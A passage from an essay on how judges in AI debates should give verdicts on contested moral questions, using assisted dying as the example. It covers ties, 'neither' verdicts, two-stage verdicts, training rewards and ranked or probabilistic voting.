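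The compromise effect therefore justifies checking a middle verdict, but it is a poor reason to dismiss one. In the assisted dying debate, B is the middle of A, B and C. If the organiser drops A and adds a fourth position, which would allow help for any competent adult who has made a settled decision, C becomes the middle. A judge who switches from B to C when the list changes may be choosing whichever option is in the middle. A judge who supports B in both debates because it limits help to people who are already dying has a reason that doesn't depend on the list.

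### When someone has to decide

Giving the judge too many ways to avoid choosing can also make a debate useless. A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose one of them. A coin toss would do that, but a verdict of "I need more information" would not, and the kidney won't stay usable while the judge waits. Refusing to decide usually favours whatever is already in place. In a country that forbids assisted dying, a tie between keeping the ban and lifting it leaves the ban in force, although the judge thought lifting it was just as good.

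An unexplained tie in an AI debate lets the judge avoid a hard decision and leaves people unsure what the judge decided. Critics made the same complaint about "not proven", a third verdict that Scottish juries could return for centuries and that acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did. The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish it in 2025.

Radharapu and colleagues also accept that neutrality is not always right where people disagree. For example, they say a developer may want its model to take a stance on drinking alcohol, which is legal in some countries but not others. Counting neutral answers as good behaviour would encourage judges to be neutral about everything. The organiser can test for this by mixing in a few near-consensus questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, and should exclude any judge who calls that one a tie.

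Forcing the judge to pick a side makes a guess look like a conviction. Asking for two verdicts mostly avoids this. The judge first chooses from the full range, including "neither" and "badly put", and gives a reason. The organiser then asks which position the judge would choose if the decision had to be made today. The organiser takes the second answer as the decision and uses the first to assess how much confidence to place in it.

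### Training a model, advising a person and settling a policy

Developers who use verdicts to train a model need comparisons they can turn into rewards. The simplest option is to pick one winner, with half a point each for a tie. Mahajan and colleagues show that allowing neutral answers can help or hurt. When models could be neutral about abstract values but still had to choose in concrete dilemmas, their choices better matched the values they ranked highly. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could be neutral in both, so few choices remained that the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

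Developers should leave tied debates on contested moral questions out of the training data rather than break the ties at random, even though this loses some data. If every debate about assisted dying has to produce a winner, training will teach the model that one side is right, however unsure the judges were.

Someone who wants advice usually has time for a fuller answer. A patient's daughter who is working out what she thinks can use probabilities, reasons and a note that the question is badly put. A single confident answer is more dangerous here than it looks, because one model may advise thousands of people. In a version of the kidney experiment without a coin, about 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' choices. Someone who asks the same model twice may therefore not discover that people disagree, as they probably would by asking two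 friends.

A policy debate has to end in a rule, so the last vote should be between definite options, including the present law. Earlier votes can be more open. The table below shows what the 100 deliberators in the assisted dying example would report after a debate between A and C, assuming it changed no one's ranking.

| Verdicts allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| A or C | C wins by 53 to 47 |
| A, C or "neither" | C 40, A 35, "neither" 25, if everyone who prefers B chooses "neither" |
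| A ranking of A, B and C | B beats each of the others |
| Probabilities, if each judge gives 60%, 30% and 10% to first, second and third choices | B 38%, C 33%, A 30% |
| Probabilities, if each judge gives 80%, 15% and 5% | C 36%, A 32%, B 31% |

Allowing a tie would not have helped, because each of the 25 people who prefer B can say which of A and C is worse. A "neither" verdict shows that a quarter of the panel wanted something else, but only the ranking shows that B would beat both of the positions in the debate.

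The average probabilities put B first when judges are unsure and last when they are confident, even though no judge's order of preference has changed. Probabilities work well for expressing one judge's doubt, but using them to choose a law is risky because a few very confident judges can outweigh a larger number of cautious ones. For a public decision, the panel should rank every listed position and then take a final vote between B and the current law.
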